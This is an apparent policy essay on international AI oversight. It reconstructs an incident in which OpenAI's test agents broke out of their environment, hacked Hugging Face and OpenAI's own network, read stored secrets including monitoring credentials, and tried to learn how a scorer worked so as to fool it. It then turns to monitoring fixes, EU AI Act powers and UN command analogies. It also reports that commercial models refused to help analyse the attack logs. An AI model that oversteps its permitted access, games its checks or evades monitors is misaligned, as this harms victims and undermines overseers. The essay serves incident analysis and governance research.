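| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face | Possibly Hugging Face's detection system | – |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out | Hugging Face | About 2½ days after entry |
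| By 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack to law enforcement | Hugging Face and the police, but not the source | At most 3 days after containment |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | Everyone, but not the source | 3 days after containment |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affects its data | Neither company knows the cause | 1 day after the notice |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 shows agents attacking OpenAI's own network; staff start stopping the tests at 17:37 | OpenAI | 6 days after containment |
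| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies | 9 days after entry |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it | Everyone | 1 day after the link |

Press accounts give different lengths for the attack, mainly because they start counting at different points. Hugging Face's recovered log runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026), but for the first two days the agents were still working from other companies' computers. Hugging Face later corrected its wording to distinguish the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents spent inside its systems (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

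It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's own notice, published on Thursday 16 July, says it detected the attack "earlier this week". Software may have flagged something on Saturday that nobody understood until later. This is a guess, but it would fit with a change Hugging Face has since made to its alerts, so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

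The date of the police report is not public, but Hugging Face's notice mentions the report, so it was made by 16 July. Reuters' sources identified the agency that received it as the FBI, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* in The Straits Times. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

Reuters also dates the companies' first conversation about the hack to around 20 July, while OpenAI's report has its staff contacting Hugging Face on the 17th. Both can be right, because on the 17th OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, working from a talk OpenAI gave in early August, puts that contact on the 16th. The later written report is probably the better source.)

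The companies' accounts differ more seriously over who discovered the cause. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally. Reuters' sources said the company realised its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI said that reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them, and its August report supports Reuters' account on the main point. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face at the time.

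The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If the companies had exchanged technical traces on 17 July, when they were already in touch, they might have found the link three days sooner, though it is not clear when Hugging Face first saw the server's name.

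### Who could have stopped the agents

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at every point in the timeline, and some of its staff knew enough to do so. In late May a team saw agents reaching the internet from an environment meant to prevent that. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and told its vendor about the flaw. Two days later the tests were running again. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant.

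The company concluded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". This seems too lenient, because by 5 July its own responders had evidence that agents under test had broken into a company system. That was enough reason at the time to keep the test switched off until somebody had explained why it happened.

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems, but they kept running at OpenAI for six more days and took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July. Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack. It turned to commercial AI models to help sort through more than 17,000 logged actions, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.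 Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights that it could run on its own machines. A shared oversight body that investigates incidents would need its own capable model ready in advance, or it could lose hours to the same problem.

The agents also used accounts and computers at other companies. At Modal Labs, a cloud host, they worked through a customer's application. Modal could have switched that application off, but nothing in the published reports suggests that it knew the agents were using it. OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services and said it would notify the services' owners, but it could do so only after its own investigation had identified those services. Even if a host had known and cut off access, this would probably only have delayed the agents, because they had other services to turn to.

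The police had a report of the crime but no suspect. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it did not know which model was used in the attack, or whether a company was running it or someone had downloaded it. Police forces can seize servers in several countries at once, but only if they know which servers to seize. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research groups and the affected companies, but no government agency.

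Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A prosecution could punish carelessness, if the law covers it at all, but it would not have shortened any of the delays in July.

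### What OpenAI's monitoring missed, and what it promises now

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It says the safeguards on its commercial products would have made a large difference. Filters that screen customers' requests would have flagged the models' answers in the hacking test as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its coding product reduced the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky steps before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sample OpenAI tried.

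OpenAI has also extended a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Before July, OpenAI used the monitor mainly on its own staff's coding agents and much less on research tests. The company says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These are OpenAI's own tests, run after the company knew what it was looking for. They also concern detection, and on 27 June detection worked. The alert arrived, people looked into it, and they let the test go on. OpenAI's new response rules therefore matter more than its new monitor:

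- The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.
- It is also building tools to find and halt every test of a given kind, or every test using a given kind of agent, across the company.

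Under the second rule, staff would need proof of a false alarm to continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop. The rule would also have helped on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. Less than three hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). A pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the secrets.

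OpenAI has set itself no comparable deadline for notifying anyone outside the company, including victims and governments. Its plan includes deciding who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate".

Even a willing developer can take days to complete a halt. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July and reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down by 23 July. On 25 July it ended training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. It later found one more saved version still in use, which it shut down on 29 July. An outside party that orders a halt should ask for a list of running copies and a way to check it, because the developer may not have a complete list.

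### Six days on OpenAI's premises

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, carried out the closest thing to an outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps, so they spent six days on site instead of the planned two. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records.

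The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. It also limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The inquiry also did not cover how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned repairs, so it did not check OpenAI's statements about what its monitoring would have caught. The three had not seen the company's report before it came out.

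OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems or question the prototype that had done most of the work. They were free to describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except for cuts they flag in the text, one of which concerns how OpenAI trained and used the prototype.

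Wijk and colleagues had too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They admit they cannot rule out that it misled them.

The arrangement still had advantages. It produced a long public account within a month, and the investigators found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, which people facing a legal inquiry often are not. Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's initial claim that the agents were after the test's answers, concluding that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

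A body with legal powers could have set its own terms for the investigation. It could have started with the events of May and questioned the staff who let the test continue on 27 June. It could have taken records directly instead of receiving a selection, and made OpenAI keep the prototype available for examination in a sealed environment. It could have left trade secrets out of the published report while still requiring OpenAI to disclose them to investigators. It could also have checked six months later whether the 30-minute rule was in force. All this is inferred from the gaps in the voluntary terms, and the body could still have used these powers only after the damage, unless it already had evaluators embedded at OpenAI in May.

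In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from 13 May, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* in The Straits Times. He and others who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that this earlier attempt succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers say the activity went further than the company's report described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

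### Reporting between governments

Both companies are American, so one country's police and courts could deal with the case. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If the victim had been Chinese instead, it would have spent nine days under attack or investigating, with traces leading towards a US company that believed it was not involved.

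The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for such cases. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials announced plans for an incident line before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, though the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The wider talks are also meant to cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in control of them.

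EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not settle what counts as serious, who would staff the channel or what either side must do after a warning. The next round of talks was still pending on 17 November, and it is unclear whether it has taken place since.

The threshold would decide whether a case like Hugging Face counted. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. That would cover a similar attack on a Chinese company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, neither government would have had to contact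 the other about Hugging Face. The lower threshold looks better for an early warning system, but it would mean more calls, and each call would reveal something about a developer's unreleased models. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects such information.

A hotline would have given the other government at most one day's notice that OpenAI was responsible for the attack. The US government could have learned of the attack itself from Hugging Face's police report, but before 20 July nobody could have told it who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day. Triolo therefore argues that both countries first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and staff with the technical knowledge to handle the reports.

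A US task force set a reporting requirement in October. How useful it would be in a case like this one would depend on whether it covers models that only a developer's own staff use, and on when the reporting period starts. Constantin doubts that the EU's reporting rules cover OpenAI's prototype. A reporting period that starts when a company recognises an incident would have started on 19 or 20 July, too late to help Hugging Face, whereas one that starts at the first sign of agents outside their permitted environment would have started in May.

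In a letter on 13 October, a group of scientists called for a registry of AI incidents. Unlike a hotline, a registry could match reports from people who do not know that they are describing the same event. To do that, it would have to accept reports from victims who cannot name their attacker, and from developers about near misses that have harmed nobody yet. Developers will be reluctant to report near misses. In July OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, and few companies in that position would volunteer that their agents had got out of a test. Reporting would therefore have to be mandatory, and the early reports probably confidential. Somebody would also have to read the reports and compare the technical traces in them within hours.

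## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office in Brussels is the nearest working example of a shared oversight body. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models on behalf of all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models, ask them to withdraw a model from the European market and fine them. These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has formally used only its power to demand documents. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a developer is still testing.

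### Who supervises what

The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models and assigns that work to the AI Office. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, such as a tool that sorts job applications. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, calls this a hybrid model and notes that researchers still see the national part as dominant, with a risk of uneven enforcement.

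The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office more of the supervision. Under the new Article 75, the Office alone supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, as well as AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. Even when the maker developed the model, national authorities still supervise AI in some sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products such as medical devices.

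The member states have little say in individual cases. Each has a seat on an AI Board, but the Board only advises. The Office must consult it before evaluating a model and inform it about other measures. The French government could not veto a case against Mistral, for example, whereas a permanent member of the UN Security Council could protect its own developers. The Office is also legally the same body as the Commission, which avoids the limits EU law sets on delegating power to separate agencies.

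National authorities must help the Office with inspections on their territory. They can also ask it to investigate a system within its remit, and it has up to four months to say whether it will. If a national investigation stalls because a developer won't share information about its model, the Office can enforce access and must pass on the relevant information within 30 days.

Member states were supposed to name their authorities and a single national contact point by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. National authorities have also had little chance to practise enforcement, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

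### From an alert to a fine

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as through cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the Commission can designate others. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Office could therefore learn of a large training run before it ends, if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe.

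The Commission's online edition of the amended Act sets out the enforcement powers in Articles 90 to 93 and 101.

| Step | Article | What it allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | A scientific panel of 60 independent experts warns the Office about a model | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
| Documents | 91 | The Commission requests the developer's records and any other information it needs to check compliance | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
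| Evaluation | 92 | The Office or outside experts test the model, through an API or other technical means, including source code | The documents were insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures | 93 | The Commission requests compliance, steps to reduce a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; a request to reduce a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
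| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

An alert needs majority support from the panel, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to a guide to the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The Office can also act without an alert.

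"Request" is a mild word for what Articles 91 to 93 allow, since the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For the largest developers the limit is the 3%. (Press reports of fines up to 7% refer to other breaches of the Act.)

Before requesting a measure, the Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the developer of a systemic-risk model then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Binding commitments could be useful after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's new rule that staff pause a test if they can't clear an alert within 30 minutes is only a company policy. If OpenAI offered it as a commitment and the Commission made it binding, breaking it could lead to a fine.

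Developers in the EU have the protections that Anthropic found lacking in the US commerce secretary's letter of June 2026. The Commission must give reasons for a request and present its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This process takes much longer than the US action, which took two models offline in five hours.

### If a US developer refuses access

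Suppose a US company sells a model in Europe that it trained with compute above the threshold. A majority of the panel's 60 experts vote to warn the Office that the model can plan attacks on power grids. When the Office requests documents, the company sends a report with little detail and refuses to let the Office test the model.

The Act applies to this company even though it is based in America. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established (reproduced with the amendments marked in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The company must also appoint a representative in the EU to receive the Office's requests.

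The Office would consult the Board and set a deadline for access. If the company still refuses after the deadline, the Commission can fine it for that alone, without showing that the model is dangerous. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the fine could reach €1.2 billion.

The Commission could also request the model's withdrawal. Under the wording of Article 93, a request to reduce a risk depends on an evaluation, which the company has just prevented, but a request to withdraw the model does not. The Office may therefore be able to ask for the harsher measure without testing the model. The company would presumably object that this is disproportionate, and the Commission would reply that it had tried the milder route first. This is an inference from the text, and a court might read it differently.

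If the company ignored that request too, the Commission could impose another fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until a company complies, but only where it explains how to set the amount. The only power it lists is the power to impose fines, so a very rich company might decide to pay them and still not comply.

The Office has stronger powers over the company's own chatbot, because the chatbot is an AI system as well as a way of using the model. The Office can prohibit or withdraw the chatbot after notifying the national authorities concerned. Under Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, its officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police where appropriate, and a judge must approve the inspection first where national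 law requires it. But the Office has these powers only for supervising AI systems, so it could not simply use them to win a dispute over the model.

The right of entry covers only premises in the EU. If the weights are on servers in Virginia, no European official can examine, seize or delete them there, and the Commission cannot order the American host to end a training run. A developer could also comply by leaving the European market. It could then keep using the model internally, even to build the next one, and its AI agents could still reach computers in Europe.

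A developer that left the EU market would lose its European sales, and people disagree about how much influence that gives the EU. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) describe two arguments in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for Europe, so EU rules need not affect anyone else. The other is that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to safety measures in the model itself, which are too expensive to vary by market and so become a worldwide minimum for those companies. The second argument seems stronger for safety measures built in during training. Neither argument covers a company that would rather leave the EU market, or one whose most dangerous model is not for sale.

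The developer's government may also refuse access. After the US export order, it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Under another such order, a company might face criminal penalties at home for giving access and a fine from the EU for denying it. Since the fine requires intent or negligence, the company would surely argue that it had no choice.

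### What the Office has enforced so far

*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice. The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases that these dialogues don't resolve. It held such talks with developers for a year before August. Most of the relevant companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, have signed the voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the Act.

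Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, including outside testing and how developers monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so most of the early requests concerned copyright and transparency rather than safety.

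The summer's break-ins were the Office's first hard case. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI can have given only about a day's notice of its attack on Hugging Face, because it announced its role the day after discovering it. Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. It wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

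On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission has sent requests and is assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no fine and no request to withdraw a model.

Proceedings would have to settle whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. According to an official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules to a model under test, but they do apply once the model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

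The second route looks more promising for part of the OpenAI case. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so if it was on sale in Europe, OpenAI already had a duty to assess its risks. Most ran on the unreleased prototype, and for those the Commission would probably need its broader theory. Even if the courts accept that theory, the Office's authority would begin only after the agents had escaped. A shared oversight body meant to prevent escapes would need power over testing and internal use from the start.

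### Staff, pace and pressure from Washington

The Office had about 125 staff in October, according to AFP. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect. Days later, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more people would join the Office to monitor companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has far too few people for the risks. Monitoring even one incident can take a great deal of work. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had far more records than they could read themselves.

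Others worry more about the pace. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which was among the organisations that urged the Commission in July to use its powers early, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Uuk summarises an open letter to the European Council in which three more organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The letter asks the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology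 Stability Board for AI.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responds that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already made developers hand over information, but he gives no details. He rejects, on the same grounds as the official quoted above, the claim by Benifei and three other lawmakers that the Act leaves Europeans unprotected during testing.

Some of the criticism of the Office's pace seems unfair. The Office sent its first formal requests within a month of getting its powers, and a badly prepared case could fail in court and weaken every later one. The staff shortage is harder to excuse, because the EU knew the starting date two years in advance. The shortage also limits how the Office can use its powers, since an evaluation under Article 92 needs people who can test a frontier model at least as well as its developer can.

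The Office also depends on the Commission's willingness to quarrel with the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade deals, so a fine on OpenAI could easily become part of a larger bargain. Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the Office's political backing and operational independence. States that set up a shared oversight body could reduce this problem by separating the people who decide on orders from those who negotiate tariffs.

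### Regulators in the rest of the world

A shared body with a small staff might leave most enforcement to national regulators. Schwab and colleagues examined what such regulators could do in twenty "AI middle powers", their term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence through their markets, their region or their own rule-making. The sample includes the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

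The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and proposals as they stood on 30 July 2026, and classified each relevant provision separately. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models; prohibiting certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded the absence of a rule in a jurisdiction where they could confirm it.

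Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Four in five of the responsible institutions have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Almost every body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on what it finds, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The percentages give equal weight to a sentence in a strategy paper and an article in a statute, so they are a poor measure of how strict any one country is. The absence of binding evaluation duties is more informative because it doesn't depend on how provisions are counted.

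If a shared body sent these regulators an order today, most could at best study the model and write a report. A treaty would have to require each member to give a named authority the power to demand access, stop a service and penalise a refusal. It would also need a way to deal with members that miss the deadline for doing so. Most EU states apparently missed the Act's binding deadline for their contact points.

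To stop a training run, the body needs a capable authority wherever there are frontier developers and very large data centres, which mainly means the United States and China. The regulators in these twenty places matter less for that, but they could block a withdrawn model from their markets, report incidents and help to trace agents on local computers. The EU chose to supervise the few developers of general-purpose models centrally, with national authorities and police helping locally. A shared body could divide the work similarly, provided that the United States and China gave it the right of entry that the AI Office has only inside the EU.

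## Command of UN forces in Somalia and Bosnia

A shared oversight body would probably borrow many of its staff from member states, as the UN, which has no army, borrows soldiers. States continue to pay, promote and discipline the troops they lend, so every soldier on a UN mission answers to both the UN and a national government. In Somalia in 1993, several contingents obeyed their own governments when the two disagreed. In Bosnia, the UN also depended on NATO's aircraft, and from 1993 to 1995 both organisations had to agree before a pilot could drop a bomb.

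### What a contributing state hands over

Armed forces distinguish several levels of authority over borrowed troops, and *Command Arrangements for Peace Operations* (Alberts and Hayes, 1995) compares these levels to owning and renting. Full command is like owning the forces. Operational control is like a long lease, in which a commander may give the troops tasks for a set period or mission while their own state continues to manage them. Tactical control is closer to a short-term rental and covers local movements. A contributing state, one that lends troops or staff to a joint operation, hands over operational control but keeps full command.

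Under the Clinton administration's policy, a UN commander with operational control of American troops could assign them tasks, but could not change their mission, send them outside the agreed area, split up their units, or promote or punish them. Canadian law never allows a foreign commander to take national command of Canadian forces, according to *Legal framework of UN peacekeeping forces and issues of command and control* (2009). One way around such laws is to put officers from the contributing states on the UN commander's staff, so that troops can receive their orders from a compatriot.

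The UN's own rules make much the same division in different terms. The policy on authority, command and control that the UN approved in October 2019 has four levels (United Nations, 2019).

| Level | Who holds it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN operational authority | The Secretary-General and, through him, the head of the mission | Using the troops for the tasks in the mandate, for an agreed period and in an agreed area |
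| UN operational command and control | The mission's military commander | Giving tasks and objectives to units and individuals |
| UN tactical command and control | Commanders further down | Detailed local direction of movements |
| Administrative control | The senior officer of each national contingent | Pay, personnel and supplies |

The policy does not define "full command", but contributing states keep its most important parts. Only they can punish their soldiers, and they can withdraw them early if they give notice.

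The policy forbids soldiers on a UN mission to act on instructions from their own government. A soldier who receives such instructions must tell his UN superiors, and if the instructions contradict UN orders, UN headquarters in New York raises the matter with the government concerned. The policy does let a government intervene if its contingent's senior officer objects to a task, perhaps because it conflicts with his country's military doctrine, and the mission's leaders can't resolve the objection. The officer may then refer it to his government, which can negotiate with the head of UN peacekeeping.

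The heaviest penalty the UN can impose on a soldier is to send him home, whereas his own government can court-martial him. An officer who receives contradictory orders from the two therefore risks a harsher punishment if he disobeys his government.

### Somalia, 1993

In May 1993 the UN took over from an American-led force in Somalia, where civil war had brought famine. Its mission, UNOSOM II, had a mandate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it could use force without the consent of the Somali factions. A Turkish general, Çevik Bir, commanded the mission. His deputy, Major General Thomas Montgomery, also commanded US forces in Somalia. As *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare* explains, Montgomery's US post kept American troops in a US chain of command.

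This mattered most for the quick reaction force, about 1,100 American soldiers who were supposed to help UN troops in an emergency. Bir could not deploy them. Montgomery had tactical control, but the US military kept operational control, and the force needed approval from US Central Command in Florida to respond, according to Wikipedia's *United Nations Operation in Somalia II*. The Rangers and other special forces who arrived in August to hunt the militia leader Mohamed Farah Aidid did not answer to Montgomery at all.

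The Italian contingent disagreed with Bir about the hunt for Aidid. When he ordered the Italians to take a position by force, they instead negotiated with Aidid's militia to reach it. The UN asked Italy to recall the contingent's commander, General Bruno Loi, but Italy refused. Foreign minister Beniamino Andreatta said Italy would stay in Somalia but wanted to discuss the mission's political objectives, The Independent reported. It also emerged that contingents from several other countries had defied Bir's headquarters and taken orders from home. The Secretary-General's spokesman, Joe Sills, called such instructions "unacceptable", but the UN could do little more than complain.

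On the afternoon of 3 October, American special forces flew into central Mogadishu to seize two of Aidid's lieutenants. Somali fighters shot down two of their helicopters and trapped the soldiers who went to the crash sites. The quick reaction force tried to reach them in trucks and light vehicles, but gunfire drove it back. It had no armour, because the US defence secretary had turned down Montgomery's request for tanks in September. Montgomery's staff had to ask the Pakistani contingent for tanks and the Malaysians for armoured carriers. American infantry rode in the carriers with Malaysian drivers they had never trained with. The convoy left shortly before midnight, about seven hours after the first helicopter came down. Eighteen Americans and a Malaysian died, along with hundreds of Somalis.

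A Security Council commission of inquiry investigated the attacks on UN personnel, and its 95-page report came out in June 1994 as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*. The commissioners stressed the harm done by the Italian refusal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report*. They also found that the Rangers and the quick reaction force had a decisive influence on the whole operation, although the UN did not control them. They criticised the UN's own political advisers for not telling the troops about the political effects of their actions, so soldiers often walked into ambushes.

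A single chain of command would not have prevented the losses of 3 October, because the raid was risky no matter who ordered it. It might have shortened the rescue, because the UN contingents with armour could have been on standby. Italy's preference for talks looks better in hindsight than it could have looked to Bir at the time. After the battle, President Clinton called off the hunt for Aidid and announced that US troops would leave by the end of March 1994. A contingent that disobeys may be right about the policy, but the force commander still cannot plan an operation without knowing which orders his troops will follow.

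### The dual key in Bosnia

The UN sent a force, UNPROFOR, to Bosnia mainly to help deliver aid during the war that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia. In 1993 the Security Council also told it to deter attacks on six "safe areas", including the town of Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded a mostly Muslim population. UNPROFOR's commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops for this. The Council approved 7,600 and relied on the threat of NATO air power to make up the difference.

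The fullest account of what happened is the United Nations report *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), which Kofi Annan presented as Secretary-General. Annan had run the UN's peacekeeping department for much of the war, and he includes himself among the officials who were deeply reluctant to use air power. His involvement makes the report's criticism of the UN more credible than its defence of particular officials.

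In August 1993 NATO's governing council approved a dual key, a rule requiring two authorities to agree before anyone acts. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, an air strike needed the agreement of the UN Force Commander and the NATO commander for southern Europe, and each needed authority from his own organisation.

The UN also insisted on distinguishing close air support from air strikes. Close air support meant attacks on forces that were firing on UN troops at that moment. Air strikes could hit targets far from the fighting for a broader military or political purpose. Confusion between the two later caused hours of delay at Srebrenica.

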